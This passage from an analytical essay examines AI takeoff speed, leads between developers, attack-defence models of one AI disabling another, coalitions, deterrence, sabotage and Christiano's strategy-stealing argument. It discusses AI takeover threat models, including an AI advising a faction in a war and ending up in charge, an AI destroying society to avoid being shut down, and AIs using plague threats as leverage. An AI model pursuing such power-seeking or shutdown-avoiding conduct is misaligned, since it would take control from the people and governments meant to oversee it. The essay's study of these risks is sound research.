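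Secrets also leak when engineers change employers and take months of experience with them. Bostrom expected fewer such leaks as AI systems did more of the work, since an AI has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe. The people left at the company might understand less and less of what its systems had discovered.

In a comment on Kokotajlo's review, a reader suggested that leaks depend largely on social processes, which would speed up less than the technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this makes a decisive lead more likely than in earlier periods of acceleration, but he wasn't sure it would outweigh the shortening of leads in clock time. His uncertainty seems right, because slow leaks help the leader only if leaks are the main way discoveries spread. If most progress comes from published research that AI systems read and build on within hours, slow leaks make little difference.

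### How far apart developers are now

Leads between AI developers are already much shorter than most of those in Bostrom's table. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's figures on how long each model has held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held it for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the company's o1 held it second-longest, for just over three months. The top position has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time at the top has been about seven weeks.

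Seven weeks may understate how long a company leads, because a company's new model can displace its own previous one. The short time at the top also doesn't mean that the leaders have slowed down, since Epoch AI found that the top score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A lead of the same number of weeks is therefore a larger lead in capability than it used to be.

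*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or eight points on the index. It had earlier put the gap at three months and seven points.

The four months measure how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's current score. The clock-time lead is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current score. These are the same for two identical cars, but they can differ a lot for AI models. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. If open developers advance at that pace, they will need more than eight months, not four, to reach the closed models' current level.

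The figures differ partly because scores rise in jumps. A new closed model often overshoots the score that an open model later matches, so the calculation starts from a later date than it would if progress were smooth. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives a similar example from a different combined score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had scored 60 by then.

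The gap between the United States and China overlaps with the gap between closed and open models, because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's data. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and Epoch gives it a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, had passed that level five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. The scores are uncertain, and Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If its true score is at the low end, the lag is more than eight months, because GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. The lag also varies by skill, and open models were about seven months behind in a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture.

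American companies are only a few weeks apart, so by Bostrom's comparison several could be in takeoff at once, even if takeoff lasted only two or three months. A Chinese developer five months behind would miss a takeoff that short, but it would be well into its own before the leaders finished one that lasted 24 months. This assumes the lag stays at five months. If research became ten times as fast everywhere, and the developer still needed the same number of steps to catch up, the lag would shrink to about 15 days. If only the leaders' research sped up, the lag would be at least five months, and the leaders would make ten times as much progress in each of those months.

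### Released models and internal ones

These figures all come from models that outsiders can test. A developer can use a model for its own research before releasing it, and during takeoff this head start would matter more than any public ranking.

Public rankings show the true lag between two developers only if both hold their models back for equally long. Suppose the leader uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, while the follower releases its own after one month. If the public lag is four months, the true lag is six months. The error grows if the leaders stop publicizing their progress, as Kokotajlo imagined. In the extreme case, the leader stops releasing new models, and the follower appears to catch up while falling further behind.

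A model can also have large effects before its general release. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and it gave selected partners access before the public. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch doesn't show that Mythos found most of them, but the timing suggests that restricted access was already valuable. Partners who could repair their software first had an advantage over everyone who had to wait, and that advantage would not have appeared in any ranking of public models.

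Nobody outside the companies knows how large internal leads are. A seven-week turnover at the top of the public index is evidence against a hidden lead of several years, because a company that far ahead would probably have released something to beat its competitors. It is much weaker evidence against a hidden lead of six months.

### Behind or ahead

Spillovers can keep an aligned project competitive if it is slightly slower than its rival. In the second of the two models above, the aligned project has 95% of the rival's capability under exponential growth when half of the rival's progress is open to both. This requires the rival to publish, sell or lose a large part of what it discovers. The aligned project must also be able to use those discoveries without giving up its precautions, which it can't do if they work only in designs nobody can make safe.

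The aligned project also has fewer ways to learn than its rival. If it refuses to steal, it can learn only from publications, purchases and new employees. Suppose half of the leader's progress is available to honest followers and 90% to dishonest ones. A dishonest follower then stays almost level with the leader even under hyperbolic growth, while the aligned project, at 87%, is clearly behind both.

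When the aligned project is ahead, the same spillovers shrink its lead. If it starts three months ahead and makes 10% of its progress by itself, its lead falls to only 11 days once research is ten times as fast. A one-month safety test would have left it well ahead at the beginning, but would now put it behind. Rivals can also steal from the aligned project, even if it refuses to steal from them. A rival that steals an aligned model avoids the alignment work, but it can also retrain the model to remove any restrictions it dislikes.

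The length of takeoff matters mainly because some of the processes that help slower projects catch up run at human pace. Over ten years, employees change jobs, patents expire, courts break up monopolies and spies steal secrets, so a lead is hard to keep and a project can easily survive a small slowdown. In a two-month takeoff, almost none of this has time to happen, and the aligned project's position depends on where it starts and whether its rival still publishes or sells anything its AI systems produce. But if every developer keeps its discoveries secret, a long takeoff helps a slower project little more than a short one.

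An aligned project that doesn't know whether it will end up ahead or behind might publish its safety methods and keep its other discoveries to itself. Rivals could then adopt the precautions more easily without catching up in capability. But safety methods are hard to separate from capability advances, since some alignment methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also make models more useful.

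## When a lead is enough to overpower everyone else

A project can keep its lead through takeoff and still do little harm to the projects behind it. If the leader only sells better products, the careful company loses customers but keeps its computers, its staff and some say over the future. It loses all of these only if the leader can overpower it. Even then, the leader gains little if governments can overpower the leader, so it needs an advantage over the whole world to settle who shapes the future.

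Bostrom calls a lead this large a decisive strategic advantage, one that is enough for complete world domination. An actor can have such an advantage and never use it.

Being first with a powerful technology is not the same as having a lead big enough to overpower everyone else. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for about four years, and it did not take over the world. In Grace's online reading group, one reader thought it could have done so by bombing Soviet cities and building more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Either the United States had a decisive advantage and chose not to use it, or it never had one. The outcome fits both explanations, so we can infer little from the restraint of past leaders about what they could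 have done.

Being richest isn't enough either. The United States is far richer than Britain, but it still couldn't safely conquer Britain, which has its own nuclear weapons. Grace points out that AI could do more valuable work than all of humanity without anyone gaining a decisive advantage, because its copies might work for many different owners. Willingness to use force is also separate from the ability to win, since a terrorist group may be willing to fight the whole world with no chance of winning.

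### A model of attack, defence and lag

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models when a leading AI can disable the next one. The draft does not seem to have been published in a journal. The Center for AI Safety's page *Simon Goldstein* lists no journal for it, but marks another paper by the same pair as published.

In the model, each AI pursues its own goals and seeks power. An *attack* is any action that permanently disempowers an opponent with no defence in place, and a completed *defence* stops every attack. The model doesn't specify what either would involve. "Takeoff" also has a slightly different meaning here. It is the period from an AI's creation until it is acting autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence, and it may end before the AI is superintelligent.

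Let *T* be the length of takeoff, which is the same for both AIs, and let *L* be the lag between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's. After takeoff, an AI needs a time *A* to attack or a time *D* to defend itself. Counting from the start of its own takeoff, the leader can attack at *T + A*. The follower has its defence ready at *L + T + D*. The leader therefore prevails if

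*T + A < L + T + D*

or, more simply, if *A < L + D*. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, so a long takeoff protects the follower no better than a short one. The condition also favors the leader, because the follower survives only if it can prepare a defence faster than the leader can prepare an attack, with enough time to spare to make up for its lag.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work with probabilities. In one example, someone expects the lag to last months, attack to take days, and defence to take about half as long as attack. That person might assign these probabilities to the possible orderings.

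| Order, from longest to shortest | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 70% | Leader prevails |
| Lag, defence, attack | 20% | Leader prevails |
| Defence, attack, lag | 1% | Leader prevails |
| Defence, lag, attack | 1% | Leader prevails |
| Attack, lag, defence | 4% | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 4% | Depends on the exact times |

The leader prevails whenever the attack takes less time than the lag, the defence or both, so its chance of prevailing is at least 92%. The outcome in the last two rows is uncertain because an attack longer than either one can still be shorter than the two combined. For example, a ten-day attack succeeds against a follower that lags by six days and needs five to defend.

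The 92% comes almost entirely from the assumption that the lag lasts months. In another example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the average lag is 15 units of time, attack takes 30 and defence takes 3, each with a small random spread. The leader's chance is about 0.3%. Doubling the average lag to 30 raises it to about 75%. If the units are days, a two-week precaution could turn a nearly safe position into a probable defeat.

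### When the careful project is slower

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that an alignment tax would break the assumption that every takeoff takes equally long. They suggest giving each AI its own times but don't work out the consequences.

Suppose the aligned project and its rival start together, and the aligned project is 5% slower. Its takeoff lasts *T*/0.95, so by the end it is about 0.053*T* behind, and the rival prevails if

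*A < 0.053T + D*

The outcome now depends on how long takeoff lasts. If the rival needs 30 days after its takeoff to attack, and the aligned project needs 10 days after its own to build a defence, a 24-month takeoff leaves the aligned project about 38 days behind. Its defence is then ready about 48 days after the rival's takeoff, which is too late. In a two-month takeoff, it is only about 3 days behind, and its defence is ready after about 13. The aligned project survives any takeoff shorter than about twelve and a half months.

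This is the opposite of the fear that speed turns a small gap into total victory. It assumes an attack still takes 30 days when everything else is twelve times as fast. Some parts of an attack might take that long, such as building equipment or waiting for people to act, but an AI could speed up the planning. If attack and defence times shrink in proportion to takeoff time, an attack takes 2.5 days and defence about 20 hours in the two-month case. The aligned project then needs about 4 days to complete its defence and loses at either speed.

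A project that works at full speed but starts two weeks late faces the opposite pattern.

| Disadvantage | Attack and defence times | 24-month takeoff | Two-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% slower | 30 and 10 days at both speeds | Loses | Survives |
| 5% slower | Shrink in step with takeoff | Loses | Loses |
| Two weeks late | 30 and 10 days at both speeds | Survives | Survives |
| Two weeks late | Shrink in step with takeoff | Survives | Loses |

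A fast takeoff therefore endangers a project that starts late if attacks speed up too. If attacks don't speed up, a slow takeoff endangers a project that is slower by a fixed percentage. A project that starts three months late loses in every case. Shared discoveries would shorten the lag at any takeoff speed. In a 24-month exponential takeoff, a project that is 5% slower but can use half of its rival's progress ends up about 5 days behind instead of 38, and its defence is ready in time.

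AI may also speed up attack and defence by different amounts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that critical infrastructure often runs software that hasn't been updated for years, while frequently updated programs, such as the Chrome browser, withstand attacks better. If AI speeds up attack but defence has to wait for thousands of organisations to install updates, a fast takeoff becomes much more dangerous. An AI project that only has to protect its own computers is in a better position than a power grid.

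The model also ignores differences in capability, except where they change how long attack or defence takes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use this to dispute Bostrom's claim that an accelerating takeoff is especially likely to produce a single winner, since the shape of the takeoff makes no difference in their model. They concede that it would matter if the chance of a successful attack depended on how much stronger the attacker is, which seems more realistic. Under hyperbolic growth, a rival that is three days ahead may be so much more capable that the aligned project's ten-day defence is useless.

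### Whether attack is easier

Attack has an advantage when both sides put in little effort. If a computer system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random, the chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found is 1%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a similar case to explain why more investment can eventually favor the defender. Once the defender has repaired nearly every flaw, the attacker has almost none left to use.

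Several layers of defence can also protect against a very large number of attackers. If an attack has to get through three layers, and each independently stops 99% of attempts, one attempt in a million succeeds. A fourth layer of the same quality would offset a hundredfold increase in attempts. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) likewise concludes from simplified models that a few more defences may offset exponential growth in the number of independent attackers. But the layers help less if one discovery gets an attacker through all of them, and a more capable AI is the attacker most likely to make one.

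The balance between attack and defence matters more when technology nears its limits, because followers have caught up and no project can dominate through superior capability. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), security then depends on whether the technology itself favors attack or defence. An aligned project that reaches the limit a month late might be safe from then on if the technology favors defence, but would stay vulnerable if it favors attack.

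### How a small company could rival the world

Disabling one AI project is much easier than dominating the world. Christiano's objection is about the larger task. He argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. In the comments on Grace's post, he added that even a 10,000-fold gain would give the team only a modest share of world output. A 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces.

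A richer project needs a smaller gain. One that already spends $100 billion a year would reach the same level with a 100-fold gain, but only if the rest of the world didn't make the same gain, so the size of its lead matters. At today's rate, with software efficiency tripling each year, a 100-fold lead would take more than four years to build up, even if productivity rose in proportion to efficiency. If progress were ten times as fast, a five-month lead would be enough, while a seven-week lead would make the project only about four times as productive as its followers. Christiano's objection is therefore strong if leads stay as short as they are today, unless progress becomes far faster than that or keeps accelerating.

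A reader of Grace's post suggested that, instead of outproducing the whole world, the leader might only have to overpower the armed forces of the major states, or might steal wealth faster than others could create it. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, which also requires a lot of equipment and personnel. He thought governments were much more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than the company was to get away with robbing the world.

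Christiano took more seriously the possibility that one sector suddenly becomes far more valuable than everything else. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could find itself with 90% if its kind of AI research turned out to be what mattered. The change would have to come as a surprise, because investors and governments who saw it coming could buy shares in the company, fund competitors or take it over. He thought such a sudden change unlikely, and a slow takeoff would give others more time to prevent it.

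Gaining influence over a state is another way to overcome the problem of scale. Kokotajlo compared an AI's position to that of the Spanish in the Americas, where Cortés and later Pizarro brought down empires of millions with a few hundred men. Other readers pointed out that disease had weakened those empires and that many local people had sided with the Spanish. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have help too. A takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and ending up in charge.

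This makes the required gain much smaller. A state with 10% of world output has to become about nine times as productive to match everyone else, while a small company would have to become many thousands of times as productive. But the AI has to gain and keep the state's trust, and the state has to win. The Spanish example shows that a small group can use other people's conflicts to gain power far beyond its own resources. It is weaker evidence about a world in which the potential victims know about the danger and have powerful AI systems of their own.

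Kaj Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that the important question is which abilities an AI needs, and how good it must be at each compared with humans, rather than how fast takeoff is. If attack is easier than defence in some crucial area, a small edge there might be enough, even if the AI is unremarkable at everything else and its progress has been gradual.

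Sotala also points out that an AI that depends on human-run power stations can't safely destroy the society that runs them unless it has the practical ability to rebuild afterwards. A commenter noted that this protection weakens as people automate more of their infrastructure. In a slow takeoff, automation might spread widely before any AI is superintelligent, removing an obstacle that would still exist in a fast one. An AI that expects humans to shut it down might also risk destroying society before it could support itself.

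How capable an AI must be to overpower everyone else also depends on its values. One that doesn't care about people can use crude, destructive methods, while one that cares about everybody now alive has to gain control without killing them. The same level of capability could therefore give a rival a decisive advantage but leave an aligned project without one it could use.

### Coalitions, deterrence and sabotage

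A leader also has to overcome whatever its opponents do when they see it pulling ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being one step ahead would be enough. They suggest that a decisive advantage might require, for example, AI at the thirtieth level of capability when competitors are at the fifteenth. With these illustrative numbers, the leader would be about three years ahead if each level takes 73 days, but only three months ahead if each takes six days.

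Coalitions make it harder to get that far ahead of everyone. Christiano expected groups that feared a leader to share their technology until at most a handful of factions remained. How much this helps depends on whether the members' capabilities can be added together. If capability means the number of AI researchers, two projects that each have 71% as many as the leader can together outnumber it, while fifty projects with 2% each would only match it. If capability means the ability to find strategies that nobody else can find, fifty weaker projects may still lose.

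An attack is also more likely to fail when there are more opponents. If the leader has a 92% chance of disabling each of ten followers, and the results are independent, it has a 43% chance of disabling all ten. They probably wouldn't be independent, because a method that defeats one project may defeat others with similar systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has good reason to prepare a defence instead of attacking. Projects that hide their best models might therefore deter one another.

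Hidden capabilities can also cause wars. The AIs in the model can't bargain, but in real conflicts both sides usually lose something by fighting and could do better with a deal. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that deals between AI and humans are especially likely to break down because AI capabilities are hard to measure and promises are hard to make binding. The same difficulties could affect a coalition of AI projects. A leader that is getting stronger every week can promise to leave the others alone, but they have little reason to believe it will keep the promise once they can no longer resist.

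A coalition may also fail to protect the people outside it. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) compares humanity's possible position to that of chimpanzees. No single human rules the world, but chimpanzees have little power over their future. An alliance of unaligned AI systems could similarly stop any one of them from dominating and still exclude humans and the aligned project from power.

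Nuclear weapons limit what a leader can do with superior wealth or intelligence. A state whose weapons can survive a surprise attack can inflict terrible damage in return, so the leader needs a reliable way to disable them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI might provide one, for example by making hidden weapons easier to locate. States could prepare for immediate launch if they believed, even wrongly, that a rival had this ability. They also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's argument that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, which take time to manufacture.

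Nuclear deterrence protects states better than it protects companies. An aligned project benefits only if a nuclear power would treat an attack on the project as an attack on the country, and few governments would risk their cities over damage to a company's computers. The threat of retaliation may also be less effective against an AI that has no cities to lose, unless it still depends on human infrastructure.

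Governments could instead try to stop a leader before it becomes too strong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at the second or third of five levels of computer security, and that only the fifth would keep out the most capable states. A government that fears domination might steal the leading model, or sabotage or even bomb the data centres that run it. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes making such interference a standing threat, so that each power expects its rivals to block any attempt to build superintelligence.

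A short delay can decide the outcome. In the 24-month example, the rival attacks 18 days before the slower project finishes its defence, so sabotage that delays the rival by 19 days would save the slower project. But sabotage works only if someone notices the danger in time, which is less likely in a two-month takeoff. It also threatens an aligned leader just as much as an unaligned one. An aligned project that refuses to sabotage others may have to rely on governments to do it, and they might choose the wrong target.

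Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see other problems with this kind of deterrence. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without large data centres, leaving saboteurs with fewer obvious targets. If leading projects became too secure to sabotage secretly, governments would have only the threat of missile strikes left, and a mistaken belief about what was happening inside one building could start a nuclear war. Deterrence could therefore delay a decisive advantage, but it is unlikely to prevent one forever.

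A long takeoff gives opponents more time to organise, but economic leads can also become permanent. RAND, a research organisation, simulated competing blocs that differ in their AI technology, how widely they use it, and their hardware and capital. Under some assumptions the blocs converged, while under others the gap grew until neither policy changes nor competition could close it. A bloc that falls behind may still deter attack with its nuclear weapons while steadily losing influence over the rest of the world.

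### Would an aligned project use it?

If "aligned" means loyal to the owners, whether a project uses its lead to overpower everyone else depends on the owners, and some would probably use any advantage they had. A project aligned with humanity has more reasons to hold back, since an attack that goes wrong could hurt the people it is meant to help.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe this choice with expected values. Let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds, and let *V*, *F* and *N* be the values of success, failure and not attacking. A leader attacks if

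*pV + (1 − p)F > N*

Suppose an ambitious rival gives success a value of 100, failure 0 and peaceful coexistence 60. It attacks if its chance of success is above 60%. An aligned project that values coexistence at 95 attacks only if its chance is above 95%. At the 92% chance of success in the example above, the rival would attack and the aligned project would not.

Restraint puts the aligned project at a disadvantage even if its technology is equally good. If the aligned project and its rival are equally likely to gain a decisive advantage, but only the rival would use it, the rival ends up with everything half the time. If they would otherwise share the future evenly, the rival gets 75% on average. If new chances keep arising, the aligned project has to survive all of them. When a rival has a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage in each generation of AI, the aligned project has only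 a 35% chance of getting through ten generations.

An aligned leader can reduce this risk without attacking anyone, by preparing its defence first. The follower can then succeed only if its lag plus its attack time is less than the leader's defence time, or *L + A < D*. If attack takes 30 days and defence takes 10, even a tiny lead is enough for safety. If attack takes 10 days and defence takes 30, the leader needs to be more than 20 days ahead. So a leader that refuses to attack is in serious danger only when defence takes longer than attack by more than the length of its lead.

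According to *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, a well-meaning leader might have to act first if attack is easier than defence, superior intelligence matters more than superior resources, and starting an attack takes few resources. The argument fails if these conditions don't hold and takeoff is also spread across many projects with only small gaps between them. Current leads of a few weeks suggest the gaps may be small, at least before AI takes over most of the research. But small gaps alone don't defeat the argument, and according to the essay, the three conditions probably hold.

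Acting first wouldn't necessarily mean ruling everyone. One commenter in Grace's reading group imagined an AI that blocked attempts to build dangerous systems, which it could do by disabling hardware without harming anyone, and otherwise let human societies develop as they liked. This would still require enough power to dominate the world, and people outside the project would have to trust the AI to go no further. A rival that has cut corners may also lose control of its AI, in which case the AI would win instead of its owners. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a rapid intelligence explosion makes this loss of control more likely.

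Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a future with many powerful AIs to one with a single winner. If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single winner leaves humanity with a 10% chance of a good outcome. With many AIs, about 10% would be aligned and could act as humanity's advocates. This works only if each AI's chance of being aligned is largely independent of the others', since developers who all used the same flawed method could produce no aligned AIs. The advocates would also have to keep enough influence to matter, and a long war between AIs could kill the people the advocates were trying to protect.

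## Whether good values keep their share when nobody wins outright

If no project can overpower the others, the careful company survives takeoff alongside its rivals. The important question is then how much of the future the company and everyone who shares its values will control. Christiano has argued that these actors should keep roughly the share they start with. Others fear that long competition will slowly erode that share.

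### The strategy-stealing argument

Suppose that humans with aligned AI systems control 99% of the world's resources, and unaligned AI systems control the other 1%. Christiano's argument that the humans should keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future has four premises:

1. Humans start with nearly all of the resources.
2. Whatever plan an unaligned AI might follow to gain lasting influence, humans with equal resources have a similar plan that works about as well.
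3. The influence humans gain this way is flexible, so they can decide later how to use it.
4. The long-run outcome depends mostly on who has how much influence.

If all four hold, the humans can divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the unaligned AI. Each group can do as well as the AI, so each of the 100 contestants should expect 1% of the influence.

The second premise is the *strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from game theory, where one can sometimes prove that a player isn't at a disadvantage by showing that the player could have used the opponent's strategy. The player doesn't need to watch the opponent to do this. If an unaligned AI would get rich by running a chip company, an aligned AI could run one too and pay the profits to its owners.

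The influence has to be flexible because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips doesn't have that uncertainty, but it still needs money, land and computers first, and these are just as useful to people who haven't decided what they want.

Christiano defended the fourth premise by pointing out that what anyone can eventually achieve depends mostly on distant stars, which nobody can affect yet. Human decisions might delay the settlement of space by decades, but stars and galaxies change so slowly that the delay would barely reduce what anyone could achieve. So today's decisions matter mainly because they change whose preferences count, or because they could cause extinction.

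The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proved the symmetry behind this argument in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her model, each player picks an action, and the players then divide a fixed total, which could stand for the universe. The game treats all players alike, though the division may depend on some unknown fact about the world. A coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number greater than 1, can guarantee itself an expected share of (*k* − 1)/*k*, whatever the unknown fact is.

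To see why, let *k* be 100. The coalition has 99% of the players and splits into 99 teams, each the size of the opposing side. Each team independently picks its actions at random, with the same probabilities that the opponents use. All 100 teams are then in the same position, so each expects 1%. The 99 teams don't have to share secrets with each other, which helps because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

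The coalition has to know how its opponents choose their actions, and copying them is harder in the real world than in a game. The best way to gain resources depends on where an actor is and what it already has, so the coalition would have to copy how its opponents plan around their circumstances, rather than the plans themselves. Taylor left open how it could do this.

The theorem also guarantees less to smaller coalitions. A commenter noted that in some games a coalition with almost two thirds of the players can't get more than half of the total. A minority has no guarantee. In one of Taylor's examples, everyone picks a number, and only those who picked the most popular number get anything, so a majority can secretly agree on a random number and take almost everything. If careful developers controlled only a tenth of the world's AI, symmetry wouldn't protect them.

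The theorem also assumes that the contest is symmetric, but alignment work slows the careful company down. Two identical companies should expect half each. If one of them works 5% more slowly, it gets a worse result from the same plan.

The 99% figure is most plausible if takeoff is gradual, many developers take part, and nearly all of them have solved alignment. In a fast takeoff led by an unaligned project, that project's AI might hold most of the resources before anyone else had a comparable system. The argument also fails if a small group can destroy everyone else in one surprise attack, because the majority can't copy that plan after the attack or use it against an enemy it doesn't know about.

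### Ways the assumption can fail

Christiano listed eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. He didn't sort them by takeoff speed, but the likely effect of a slower takeoff is fairly clear for most of them.

| Failure | How it puts humans at a disadvantage | Effect of a slower takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | Developers can build capable AI but can't make it want what humans want | Better, because researchers have more time |
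| Recklessness | Some actors take gambles that careful ones refuse | Better, because waiting for test results costs less |
| Coordination | AI systems with simple, explicit goals can join forces more easily than humans | Better, because humans have time to build institutions |
| Value drift | Later generations want different things | Worse, because there are more generations |
| Institutions | Organisations pursue their own measures of success | Worse, because they have longer to gain power |
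| Manipulation | Someone changes what an aligned AI's user wants | Worse, because people can't isolate themselves for years |
| Unequal persuasion | Some values are easier to spread than others | Worse, because they have longer to spread |
| Other preferences | Humans spend resources on the present | Worse, because the spending adds up |
| Human fragility | Aligned AI has to keep vulnerable people alive | No clear difference |
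| Bargaining | A minority makes threats that the majority can't copy | No clear difference |
| Simulations | Influence may also depend on events in simulated civilisations | No clear difference |

More of these failures get worse in a slow takeoff than get better, but they are not equally serious. Christiano thought AI alignment was the most important of them, and a slow takeoff helps with it. He was about ten times less worried about value drift over generations than about other kinds of drift. He sympathized with future people, who inherit the world much as he did. He also thought machines might make most decisions within 60 years, after which a new generation would only take over if people wanted it to.

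The problem of threats in bargaining seems harder to dismiss. Suppose 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99% can't credibly make the same threat, because they don't want to carry it out. Christiano had no firm view on how serious this was, but could imagine it being a big problem. Humans are fragile, so an AI that could release an engineered plague would have similar leverage, although an AI that depends on power stations and chip factories is vulnerable too.

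Humans can also lose a lot of influence by spending on the present. If the unaligned AI devotes all of its 1% to the long-run future, while humans devote only a tenth of their 99%, the AI has about 9% of the influence. Christiano called this a one-time advantage and said a majority might recover it by taxing those who save. The advantage is one-time if humans set aside a fixed part of their wealth once. But if they keep spending part of what they could have reinvested, their wealth grows more slowly and the loss compounds.

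He concluded that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to use for planning. One reviewer of his essay found the list of failures more convincing than the conclusion. Most of the failures favor actors who care less about people, so it makes sense to treat equal shares as a starting point rather than a forecast.

### Can a deferential AI plan ahead?

The computer engineer Wei Dai thought Christiano had left out an obvious failure. Christiano wanted to build AI systems that serve their users' short-term preferences, including the preference to stay informed and in control. An unaligned AI can plan far ahead for a fixed goal, and an aligned AI that leaves long-term planning to people can't match plans that people are unable to think of or understand.

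Wei Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. The human may notice the program getting into better positions, but can keep up only by letting another program choose every move, which means the human no longer decides how to play.

Christiano replied that a short-term preference can be as broad as wanting to make money and stay in control of it, or wanting influence to use later. An AI acting on such a preference would look for plans useful for many long-term goals, using the same knowledge and methods as an unaligned AI. If its users would agree that rivals were gathering more useful resources, it should gather those resources too, by the users' own standards.

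Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was using "short-term" narrowly to argue that such systems are safe, and broadly to argue that they can compete. Christiano explained that he meant the preferences people would have on reflection, and acknowledged that his wording had been confusing.

Even with the terminology clear, users who can't follow a plan have to trust the AI's judgment of what they would think of it if they understood it. A company that isn't sure its AI deserves this trust will want people to check the important decisions. If a plan contains 50 such decisions and each check takes a day, the company loses 50 days, which is just over 1% of a ten-year takeoff but most of a two-month one.

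### The case that competition removes good values

Competition has overridden people's preferences before. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, so most people probably would not have chosen to farm. But farmland fed more people than the same area of wild land, and the larger farming populations tended to win fights over territory. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses this example to introduce an "evolutionary future", in which competition produces a world that almost nobody would have wanted.

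Digital minds could change much faster than farmers did, because their owners could copy the most productive ones and modify the rest. These minds might become more focused and committed to their work, or more afraid of doing it badly. Bostrom described an extreme case in which they lose the ability to have conscious experiences because consciousness doesn't help them compete, and the economy might then keep growing with nobody left to enjoy it.

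Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons" describes the same process in space, where settlers who use a star's energy for anything other than sending out more settlers fall further and further behind. Kokotajlo's gradual takeover could turn out badly in the same way if the most successful AI designs cared only about growth.

Today's world offers some evidence against this picture. Many societies keep practices that seem to hold them back, and political constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries without obviously being the most competitive ones. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom from competitive pressure might not last. Most people now live well above subsistence and have resources left over after survival, but population growth could use up this surplus once wealth reaches its limits. Technology also changes so quickly that selection has little time to favor the institutions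 best suited to any one stage. If technology eventually stops changing, selection could act under the same conditions for thousands of years.

The second reason weakens the idea that a fast takeoff protects good values from erosion, because if technology reaches its limits within months, the long period of stable competition starts earlier. A fast takeoff prevents erosion only if it produces a single winner or some other arrangement that restrains competition afterwards.

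Carlsmith examined the problem in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in July 2025. He thinks it is almost certain that human workers eventually won't be able to compete with machines, but he points out that this doesn't settle whether human values can compete. Parents who hire a guard to protect their children are using someone else's labor to serve their own values, and people might use AI labor in the same way. Their values could still put them at a disadvantage, for example if they forbid their AI to lie. Technical alignment research can't remove this kind of disadvantage, because the restriction is part of what the people want.

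He distinguishes this from races in which everyone loses, such as an arms race between two countries that would both prefer to have fewer weapons. These countries have a reason to make an agreement, even if it is hard to enforce. A paperclip maximizer would also rather not waste galaxies it could turn into paperclips, so it might agree to slow down.

No such agreement is possible with an agent that has what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values. Such an agent wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and has no further use for them. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Humans can't copy this strategy without destroying the resources they are competing for, and they can't offer the agent anything it would prefer to expanding as fast as possible.

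Carlsmith concedes that locusts are a slightly unfair choice of opponent. It would be astonishing if the strategy-stealing assumption held against every value system anyone could invent, and real competition may never produce the ones that would beat us. But he also sees gradual pressure towards locust-like values. An organisation that starts to value growth for its own sake may outgrow one that pursues it only as a means, so strongly locust-like values could develop from milder ones that already exist.

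An audience member objected that competition can reward goodness, because companies in a market have to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve people in proportion to their money. An unconscious machine built to make staples and another built to make paperclips could both gain from trade without benefiting anyone else. Markets therefore help good values only while the people who hold those values still have money to spend.

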